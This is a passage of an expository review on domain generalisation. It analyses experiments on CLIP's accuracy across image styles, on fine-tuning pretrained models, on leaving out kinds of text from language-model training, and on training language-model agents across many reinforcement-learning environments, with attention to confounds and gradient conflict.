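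Because models differ in general skill, researchers compare their *effective robustness*, which is how far a model's out-of-domain accuracy exceeds what ImageNet networks with the same in-domain accuracy would be expected to achieve. On new sets of photographs, CLIP trained on natural images had as much effective robustness as CLIP trained on ordinary web data. On sketches and other renditions, the effective robustness of the natural-image CLIP was much closer to that of the ImageNet networks.

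CLIP learned something about renditions from photographs. The tests have between 200 and about 1,000 possible answers, so guessing would score at most 0.5%, far below CLIP's 17.8%. Part of that score may still come from contamination, because a 98% pure dataset could contain about a million images of the wrong kind.

The experiment may also be confounded, as the researchers acknowledge, because they didn't control which objects appeared in each dataset. If most pictures of dragons on the web are drawings, removing renditions also removes most dragons, and the model would then fail on drawn dragons partly because it had never learned the word. This may explain some of the gap but probably not all of it, because the gap is more than 20 points and the tests are made up largely of everyday objects and animals.

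### Mixing photographs and drawings

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also mixed their two clean datasets in different proportions. With the total size fixed, the best overall result across both domains came from a mixture with a large share of each, at every size they tried. The paper is inconsistent about the best range. The text gives one to three natural images for each rendition, while the figure caption gives one to three renditions for each natural image. An even split falls within both ranges. Ordinary web data has perhaps one rendition for every four or more natural images, so it may contain too few renditions for someone who cares equally about both domains.

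In a second experiment they added renditions to a fixed set of natural images. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Models evidently learn features from photographs that are useful for drawings, but a small number of drawings helped more than a much larger number of extra photographs. Adding renditions also improved accuracy on natural images slightly, but the gains shrank quickly.

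These results show how much CLIP depends on having seen the target domain. They are weaker evidence on the value of several source domains, because the model trained without renditions had only one source, natural images. Testing whether variety helps requires removing a single style from the training data and keeping the others.

### Leaving out one style and keeping the rest

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, ran that experiment on a smaller scale. They trained CLIP from scratch on captioned natural images and added pictures from the five other styles in DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches. One style was the target in each experiment. They kept the total number of images similar across training sets.

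They also varied how much of the target style CLIP was trained on. Some training sets included sketches of certain kinds of object, and CLIP then had to recognise sketches of other kinds. This tests *compositional generalisation*, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A model trained on photographs of cats and dogs, and on sketches of cats, should ideally recognise a sketch of a dog. All the accuracies in the table are measured on the same sketches.

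| Added to the natural images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other objects in the test's answer list | 19.2% |
| Sketches of objects outside the answer list | 27.1% |
| The four other styles | 30.1% |
| The four other styles, and sketches of other objects in the answer list | 28.1% |
| The four other styles, and sketches of objects outside the answer list | 36.9% |
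| The four other styles, and sketches of all objects in the answer list | 44.3% |

Adding four styles raised accuracy on the unseen fifth from 19.5% to 30.1%, closing about 43% of the gap to the model trained on every domain. This is direct evidence that more varied sources can help in an unseen domain when the amount of data stays about the same. Training on natural images alone gave 0.44 times the accuracy of the model trained on every domain, close to the ratio of 0.4 that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found with far more data. Adding the four styles raised the ratio to 0.68, and the corresponding figure for clip art was 0.75.

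CLIP's accuracy on an unseen style depends on which styles it trains on as well as how many. When Kempf and colleagues added training styles one at a time, some raised accuracy a lot, others had little effect, and a few lowered it slightly. The unseen style, sketches, was not very far from the sources, because sketches have much in common with clip art and paintings.

Some exposure to the target domain can be worse than none. Adding sketches of other objects in the answer list lowered accuracy from 30.1% to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP learns a shortcut, assuming that a new sketch probably shows one of the objects it saw sketched in training. Sketches of objects outside the answer list don't create this problem in the test, and adding them raised accuracy to 36.9%. The shortcut resembles the hospital clue in the chest X-ray experiments. A developer who has target data for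 only a few diseases should therefore check whether adding that data makes the model overlook other diseases.

The same comparison may explain why removing near-duplicates had so little effect in 2023. The filtering took out the sketches most similar to the test images but left millions of other renditions, so the remaining data was much like the training set used for the 36.9% result.

#### Why quick drawings failed

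Training on a variety of styles didn't help CLIP recognise quick drawings, which are crude doodles of a few lines. Even after training on all the other styles and on quick drawings of some objects, it recognised 50.7% of quick drawings of those objects and only 1.7% of quick drawings of other objects. It had learned something about the style but couldn't apply it to objects it had seen only in other styles.

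Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions were the problem. Half of those for the added styles named the style, as in "a quickdraw of a dog", which could have led CLIP to keep quick drawings apart from other pictures. When they retrained it with captions that never named a style, the final vectors for quick drawings moved closer to those for other images, but accuracy on the unseen objects was still only 0.7%.

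For each kind of object in each style, they then identified the neurons that most affected the network's answer and the connections between them, together called a *circuit*. Circuits for quick drawings overlapped less with those for other styles (similarity 0.218) than the other styles' circuits did with one another (0.268). If the network uses separate circuits for quick drawings, what it learns about violins from photographs won't help it recognise a quick drawing of one. This explanation fits the results, but the evidence is only correlational and comes from a single style on which the network failed.

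The general pattern held with two larger base datasets, two other network designs and a different contrastive objective. Ordinary classifiers trained without captions also improved with more styles, though they remained less accurate than CLIP. The base datasets ranged from about half a million to 10 million images. Kempf and colleagues lacked the computing power for a larger test, but they suggest LAION-Natural as a base dataset for it.

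### What further training adds to a pretrained model

Most developers take the pretrained CLIP model and *fine-tune* it, meaning that they train it further on their own source domains. Ding, Liang and colleagues (2025) do this on five standard image collections in *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization*. When they fine-tuned on camera-trap images pooled from several locations, they found that in the later stages a lower loss at one location tended to come with a higher loss at others. To avoid this, they fine-tune a separate image network for each source and merge the parameters. They report better results than existing methods, but such a comparison can't show how much of the accuracy the model already had before fine-tuning.

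Teterwak and colleagues tried to separate the two contributions in their study of large-scale pretraining. They first tested whether a model does well on images that resemble something in its pretraining data. For each target image, they found the most similar image in LAION-400M. This similarity only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning.

A better predictor was how well the pretrained model already connected the image with its correct label. If $f_I(I)$ is CLIP's vector for the image and $f_T(T)$ its vector for the label, both before fine-tuning, the *alignment score* is the cosine of the angle between them:

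$$\text{alignment}(I, T) = \frac{f_I(I)\cdot f_T(T)}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|}$$

Accuracy on target images after fine-tuning on the source domains was close to zero for the lowest-scoring images and close to perfect for the highest-scoring ones. Teterwak and colleagues discarded images that scored below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text. They split the rest into two groups at a score of 0.21. The table gives the average accuracy for each group across the five collections.

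| Model | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Pooled training | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| SWAD | 78.6% | 51.1% |
| MIRO | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| MIRO with parameter averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| Training that includes the target domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Pooled fine-tuning made CLIP worse on both groups, and CORAL, which compares the source domains, did slightly worse than pooled fine-tuning. The more successful methods limit how much fine-tuning can change the model. MIRO keeps the model's internal features close to those of the original, and CLIPood averages the original and fine-tuned parameters. With a strong pretrained model, much of the benefit of a special method may therefore come from preserving what the model learned in pretraining.

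*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) tested CLIP on 33 datasets and found that, after fine-tuning on ImageNet, it did worse on those less like ImageNet. According to the paper, forcing a pretrained model to ignore domain differences could make it forget useful features. Its method instead trains CLIP to recognise the domain, so that the model can separate style from content.

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretrained features and largely fail to learn new ones that generalise. Their results support the first claim better than the second. CLIPood scored 9.0 points higher than CLIP without fine-tuning on poorly aligned images and 5.7 points higher on well-aligned ones, where there was less room for improvement. It did learn something useful from the source domains, since a method that only preserved pretrained features would be unlikely to gain nine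 points on the poorly aligned images.

The shortfall on poorly aligned images also depends heavily on one collection of camera-trap images. On the poorly aligned images in that collection, no method exceeded 25%, while a model trained on the target reached 83.2%. Without the collection, CLIPood trails the model trained on the target by 7.6 points instead of 18.7 on poorly aligned images, and by 0.4 points instead of 6.3 on well-aligned ones.

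The paper's split into "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining" groups also identifies images that CLIP finds difficult for whatever reason, rather than domains that pretraining lacked. Poorly aligned images often showed the labelled object as a small part of a busy scene, such as a car in front of historic buildings, and CLIP has certainly seen cars and buildings. One would expect lower accuracy on difficult images even without a change of domain.

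### Proposals for a cleaner test

Pretraining can also leak information about the target domain in smaller networks. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* took a ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled ImageNet images and compared fine-tuning the whole network with training a linear probe, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged.

| Target | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
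| Photographs (PACS) | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Art paintings (PACS) | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Cartoons (PACS) | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| Sketches (PACS) | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| Average of four styles (Office-Home) | 67.9% | 65.5% |

Learning more from the source domains raised accuracy on sketches by 31 points but did not raise it on photographs, which suggests that the accuracy on photographs came from pretraining on ImageNet. By a standard measure of distance between sets of images, photographs were the closest of the four PACS styles to ImageNet and sketches were the furthest.

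The paper recommends starting from random weights or from *self-supervised* pretraining, which uses images without labels. With one self-supervised version of ResNet-50, the linear probe averaged 43.4% on Office-Home and fine-tuning 57.3%, so the source data mattered again. But fine-tuning may also have done better simply because self-supervised features are harder to use with a linear layer. Self-supervised pretraining prevents label leakage but not domain contamination, because the network has still been trained on ImageNet's photographs. Only random weights solve both problems, but most of the usual collections are too small to train a network from scratch.

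The paper's second recommendation is to test each trained model on several target domains at once. This makes tuning on the target, deliberate or not, less effective, because it is harder to find settings that happen to suit all of them. On a collection of photographs with different backgrounds, choosing settings by target accuracy inflated the score by 1.26 points with one target, 0.84 with two and 0.72 with three. The ranking of ten methods changed when they were rerun under the new rules.

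### Leaving out kinds of text

Text from the web probably includes some legal, medical and scientific writing, so the same question applies to language models trained on it. In *DEMix Layers* (2021), researchers retrained a language model from scratch with one of its eight kinds of training text replaced by old books. They measured *perplexity*, which reflects how poorly the model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely options.

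| Kind of text | Perplexity when included | Perplexity when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 8.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical | 12.4 | 21.9 |
| Computer science | 15.7 | 25.4 |
| Reviews | 20.5 | 43.0 |
| News | 18.9 | 25.0 |
| General web text | 20.9 | 25.4 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 30.6 |

Leaving out a kind of text always made the model worse at predicting it, but by very different amounts. Perplexity rose by about a fifth for general web text and more than doubled for legal text and reviews. The remaining data probably contained more text resembling web pages than text resembling court opinions. As with image styles, the harm from leaving out a domain seems to depend on how similar the remaining domains are to it. The experiment didn't vary the number of other domains, so it doesn't show whether eight kinds of text prepare a model for a ninth better than four do. The models were also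 tiny by current standards.

*Paloma* (2023) makes such comparisons easier by measuring perplexity separately in hundreds of text domains. The paper compares models trained on different collections of text, with everything else kept the same. It reports that larger models and more training text lowered perplexity in nearly all domains, so greater scale can partly make up for a poor match between the training text and the test domain. It also proposes weighting all domains equally in the average, because a single test collection can hide poor results in rare kinds of text.

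The compute needed for retraining limits this kind of research. Testing every combination of ten kinds of text would take over a thousand training runs. *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* (2024) proposes training one small model on each part of the data, then merging their parameters to estimate how a model trained on several parts would perform. Ten parts would then need only ten such runs, plus a shared first stage of training.

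Pretraining can also help a language model with tasks that have little to do with its training text. *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?* (2022) pretrained small models on three kinds of text, including reviews and very simple stories. On tasks such as recognising palindromes and anagrams, all three did better than a model without pretraining. Since the benefit didn't depend on the topic of the text, knowledge about palindromes is unlikely to explain it. The comparison doesn't show whether combining the three kinds of text would have helped more.

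*SCOPE* (2026) provides more recent evidence, from training after pretraining. It improves the language model Qwen3-8B through self-play, in which one copy sets tasks and another attempts them. The tasks covered long-form question answering, summarisation, planning and writing. The researchers left out each kind in turn and kept the other settings fixed. After one round, training on all four kinds scored 0.24 points higher than training on the best set of three, averaged over a group of benchmarks. After three rounds, the gap was 1.55 points. Leaving out question answering lowered the score most, by 3.0 points. Variety helped overall, but most of these benchmarks are close to at least one of the training tasks, and Qwen3-8B's pretraining almost certainly included all four kinds.

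## Training language-model agents on many environments

In *reinforcement learning*, a model acts and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. A *training environment* is a setting with its own task, rules and reward, such as Sudoku or a flight-booking system, and it corresponds to a domain. Developers now train language models in hundreds of environments and hope that the models will also do well in environments they weren't trained in.

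Environments have one advantage over hospitals for studying variety, because a program can generate new Sudoku puzzles indefinitely, while a hospital has a limited number of X-rays. Computing time is still limited, so researchers have to decide whether to keep the total number of training problems fixed or increase it when they add environments.

In 2020, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on video games with automatically generated levels. Agents trained on only a few levels did much worse on new ones. But the levels of a game share the same rules, so these experiments mostly tested how agents handled new layouts.

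### Attempts, tasks and rules

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, distinguish three ways to give an agent more experience. For an agent that books flights, they would be:

- *More trajectories*: further recorded attempts at the same bookings.
- *More tasks*: new requests to the same booking system.
- *More environments*: booking systems with different tools, rules or feedback.

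A new environment should also differ in a way that an agent could notice. Let $z_{1:H}$ be the record of what an agent observes, does and receives as feedback over $H$ steps, and let $\pi$ be a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. The difference between environments $E$ and $E'$ is then

$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\ P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big)$$

where $D$ measures how much two distributions differ and $\Pi$ is the set of policies under consideration. If two booking systems store their data differently but respond identically to every action, the difference is zero and the second adds nothing.

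Zhang and colleagues argue that agents need more environments, not just more trajectories or tasks, to cope with new rules. An agent trained on many tasks in one environment maximises its score there, which may differ from its score elsewhere. They accept that more tasks may be enough for an agent that will always use the same system. Their argument shows that doing well in the training environment is a different goal from doing well in a new one, but not that training on more environments raises the score in a new one.

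### Studies in which more environments helped

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 text environments by hand. Each has a template for the question, a program that generates problems and a program that scores the answers. In the sorting environment, for example, an answer with $x$ of $N$ numbers in the right position earns a reward of $(x/N)^{10}$, so nine out of ten earns about 0.35. By the definition above, one could count all 400 as tasks within a single environment, because in each the model reads a problem and writes an answer.

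They set aside 50 environments at random for testing and formed nested sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 from the rest. The smallest contained only multiplication, the next added division, sorting and a number game, and the set of 16 added problems about logic and networks, among others. They trained four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on each set in the same way. For every model, a larger set gave higher accuracy on 2,500 problems from the 50 unseen environments. The multiplication environment could have supplied unlimited problems, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result.

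Part of the gain may come from training on environments that closely resemble the test environments. The unseen environments include a skyscraper puzzle and a problem about connecting the points of a network with the lowest total weight. The set of 256 contains other versions of both, while the smaller sets don't. The experiments with image styles had the same complication.

Training on all 400 environments also improved results outside the collection. It raised one 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training raised the average by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing time. The two training runs differed in the kind of problem as well as the variety, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of the number of environments.

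#### Environments with tools and databases

*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger-scale study with environments closer to office software. Each environment combines a database with tools for reading or changing it. One AI agent searched the web for data on a theme, and another wrote the tools and tests for them. The researchers kept a tool if it passed more than half of its tests, and ended up with 1,978 environments and 19,822 tools.

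They trained models on increasing numbers of these environments and averaged the scores on four parts of existing benchmarks: database work, web search, tool use over several turns and airline customer service. The average rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all 1,978. It rose sharply between 10 and 100 environments and again between 100 and 500, and more slowly after that.

The total gain overstates the effect of variety. The starting score of 18.4% matches the untrained model's, so the 20-point rise includes the benefit of training at all. About half of the rise comes from web search, where the score went from 7% to 47%. The main text doesn't state whether the models with more environments trained on more tasks. The test used related benchmarks rather than environments left out of the collection, so some training environments may have closely resembled the tests.

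Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, built 85 environments of a similar kind, covering areas such as finance, travel and shopping. They trained models of three sizes on random sets of 50 and 75 environments and on all 85. Scores on one benchmark of multi-turn tool use rose at each step for all three models. The gain from 75 to 85 was smaller than the gain from 50 to 75, which the researchers describe as diminishing returns. But the last step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the earlier one, so if it brought more than 40% of the earlier gain, the average gain per added environment was larger. The smaller sets probably also contained fewer training conversations.

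Xu and colleagues also compared their models with models trained on environments from two other projects, AWM and EnvScaler. The table gives average scores over four benchmarks.

| Training environments | Training tasks | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| 526 (AWM) | 3,315 | 25.5 | 28.7 |
| 191 (EnvScaler) | 11,572 | 29.6 | 32.7 |
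| 85 (EnvFactory) | 2,575 | 30.8 | 33.4 |

The largest collection of environments gave the lowest scores of the three, and the larger model did slightly worse after training on it than before. The table shows that the number of environments is a poor guide to a collection's value, but not that more environments do harm, because the projects also differ in how they made their tasks and trained their models.

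### When more environments made an agent worse

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, obtained a less encouraging result with environments that present problems as images. They collected 200 puzzles and games, including Sudoku, Othello and a maze with a locked door, and set aside 30 at random for testing. They then trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that processes images and text, on increasingly large subsets of the rest.

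The first experiment kept the total at 7,680 training problems. Performance fluctuated as environments were added, and sometimes fell. Adding environments also reduced the practice in each one, from 384 problems with 20 environments to 48 with 160. A second experiment therefore used 256 problems per environment, so the total grew with the number of environments.

| Test | Highest success rate | Success rate with 160 environments |
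|---|---|---|
| 20 familiar environments | 66.3% (with 40 environments) | 42.1% |
| 30 unseen environments | 36.4% (with 60 environments) | 23.6% |

The model trained on 160 environments did worse on both tests than the model trained on 60, even though it trained on more problems (40,960 compared with 15,360). Both averaged 256 problems per environment, so less practice in each environment cannot explain the drop. It looks like negative transfer, as when adding a second hospital's X-rays to the training data made a model worse.

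The size of the fall is doubtful, though, because the peak of 36.4% doesn't fit the paper's other results. On the same 30 unseen environments, no other version of this model scored above 22.1%, even with the researchers' best method. The table shows some of those results, with separate scores for environments that need one answer and those that need a series of actions. The researchers chose the set in the last row by a method described below.

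| Training environments | Problems per environment | Unseen, one answer | Unseen, several actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 random | 256 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| All 170 | 45 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| All 170 | 256 | 20.5 | 9.8 |
| 30 selected | 256 | 21.0 | 12.2 |

When the total number of problems was fixed, training on 170 environments worked about as well as training on a random 30. With 256 problems per environment, training on 170 did better than training on the random 30 on both scores. These results suggest that adding environments helped modestly if the training budget grew too, while a well-chosen 30 did slightly better with less than a fifth of the data. They don't support the claim that a large pool is harmful in itself.

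#### Text and images compared

To find out whether images were part of the problem, Zhu and colleagues made two versions of each of six environments, one with images and one that described the same content in text. For each version, they trained six models on one environment each and a seventh on all six. They tested the models on new problems from those six environments.

| Version | Average of the six separate models | One model trained on all six | Relative loss |
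|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 70.4% | 69.5% | 1.3% |
| Images | 48.4% | 43.2% | 10.7% |

The losses are 0.9 and 5.2 percentage points. Nearly half of the loss with images comes from a small version of Sudoku, where accuracy fell from 72.9% to 59.1%. The comparison covers familiar environments, so it doesn't show whether mixed training helps or harms a model in an unseen one.

It may also partly reflect too little training on each environment. Every model trained on the same total number of problems, so the mixed model had only a sixth as many from each environment as the separate models did. If a model needs more training to learn from images than from text, this would hurt the image version more, even without any conflict between environments.

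The separate models' scores on the five environments each wasn't trained on support this reading. Training on one image environment lowered accuracy on another in 9 of 30 cases, and never by more than 2.9 points. Training on any one of the other five environments never lowered Sudoku accuracy by more than 1.7 points, compared with the 13.8 points lost in the mixture. Training on one environment raised accuracy on similar ones a great deal. For example, training on rotating a grid of numbers raised accuracy at reading a grid in a spiral from 18.8% to 45.8%, slightly more than training on the spiral task itself did.

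#### Gradient conflict

Zhu and colleagues suggest that environments interfere with one another when they call for opposite changes to the model. For environments $i$ and $j$, let $g_i$ and $g_j$ be the directions in which a small change of the parameters would raise the reward fastest. Their agreement is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}$$

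If the cosine is negative, a small step that helps in one environment does harm in the other. This is called *gradient conflict*.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$ have a cosine of −0.6. Training on both environments moves the parameters along the sum, $(0.4, 0.8)$, and each reward rises only 40% as fast as it would with training on that environment alone. If the first gradient is twice as long, the sum becomes $(1.4, 0.8)$, which raises the first reward but lowers the second.

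The image versions of the environments had more extreme cosines than the text versions, including several strongly negative ones. Since the rules were the same in both, the format must have made the difference. The finding fits the larger loss in mixed training, but it doesn't establish that conflict caused the loss. The Fish method uses the same inner product to look for features that work in every domain, but here a negative value may only mean that two environments need different skills and compete for the same parameters.

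### Choosing 30 environments out of 200

Zhu and colleagues propose choosing environments by the abilities they train. They recorded 40 attempts at each environment, half by the model they wanted to train and half by a stronger one. GPT-5 divided the attempts into small steps, such as "identifying the target position", and merged steps with the same meaning. This produced a profile for each environment and a list of 72 core abilities.

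The method starts with an empty set $S$ and repeatedly adds the environment $e$ with the highest value of

$$\text{NewCoverage}(e, S) - \text{Redundancy}(e, S) - \text{Conflict}(e, S)$$

The first term counts the abilities the environment would add to the set, with more weight on core abilities. The second is its similarity to the most similar environment already in the set. The third is its strongest gradient conflict with any environment in the set, or zero if there is none. The process stops when the set covers all the core abilities, which took 30 environments.

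Other ways of choosing did less well on the unseen environments.

| How the training environments were chosen | Number | Unseen, one answer | Unseen, several actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Most varied descriptions | 30 | 16.3 | 8.3 |
| Most varied program code | 30 | 18.6 | 9.9 |
| Abilities, ignoring redundancy | 41 | 18.6 | 11.0 |
| Abilities, ignoring conflict | 34 | 18.5 | 6.8 |
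| Full method | 30 | 21.0 | 12.2 |

Choosing environments whose descriptions differed most was hardly better than choosing at random, so variety that a reader would notice evidently need not help a model. Without the conflict term, the method also did little better than random selection. This is the most direct evidence that gradient conflict matters, but that version chose a different set of environments, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of conflict.

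The chosen set also worked for models that were not used to choose it. On environments that need one answer, it beat a random set by 2.4 points for a larger model from the same family and by 4.9 points for a model from another family.

The test is slightly easier than it appears, because the list of 72 abilities came from all 200 environments, apparently including the 30 test environments. The method therefore selected training environments to cover abilities the test required. A developer who knows nothing about the target domain would have to guess which abilities matter.

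### Why the studies disagree

The four studies differ in their environments, their tests and their training budgets.

| Study | Training environments | Test | Training data as environments increased | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 1 to 256, text | 50 unseen environments | Same training procedure | Rose at every step |
| *Agent-World* | 0 to 1,978, tools | Parts of related benchmarks | Not stated in the main text | Rose, more slowly after 500 |
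| Xu and colleagues | 50 to 85, tools | One related benchmark | Not stated in the main text | Rose at both steps |
| Zhu and colleagues | 20 to 160, images | 30 unseen environments | Fixed total, then 256 problems each | Rose, then fell |

Some of the disagreement may come from the numbers of environments tested. Zeng and colleagues tested no number between 16 and 256, so they would have missed a peak at 60 followed by a decline if accuracy was still higher with 256 environments than with 16. This can't be the whole explanation, because *Agent-World* reports rising scores at 100, 500 and 1,000 environments.

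The kind of test is less likely to explain the difference in results. Although related benchmarks may be easier to improve on, Zeng and colleagues also found a steady rise on unseen environments. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, success also fell on the 20 familiar environments.

The number of training problems per environment doesn't explain much either. Zeng and colleagues used 128 problems in each training step, so 400 steps with 256 environments come to about 200 problems per environment, close to the 256 per environment that Zhu and colleagues used.

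The difficulty of those problems may matter more. In both studies, the model attempted each problem 16 times and learned from the differences in reward between attempts. If it solves a certain kind of problem only 1% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 85% of cases and it learns nothing from them. Zeng and colleagues replaced problems on which every attempt earned the same reward. They also started each environment with easy problems and made them harder once the model got 90% right. With 256 environments, increasing the difficulty this way worked consistently better than drawing problems from a fixed range of difficulty.

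Zhu and colleagues tried that difficulty schedule on their 30 selected environments, and it raised the two scores on unseen environments by only 0.2 and 1.5 points. Their own schedule also gave the model written hints at first and gradually withdrew them, which raised the scores by 1.1 and 4.6 points. They didn't report results for either schedule with all 170 environments, where problems that are too easy or too hard might waste more of the training.

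Images are probably the most important difference. In the 200 failed attempts that Zhu and colleagues examined, the model mostly misread the image or misunderstood the rules. When they gave the untrained model a written summary of each image, its scores on the unseen environments rose from 13.8 to 32.9 when it had to give one answer and from 9.5 to 21.4 when it had to take several actions. This was a larger improvement than any of their training methods achieved without the summaries. A model that cannot interpret the images in a game is unlikely to learn it, however many games it trains on. Repeating the experiment with 20 to 160 environments in text form would show whether the decline disappears when the model no longer has to interpret images.
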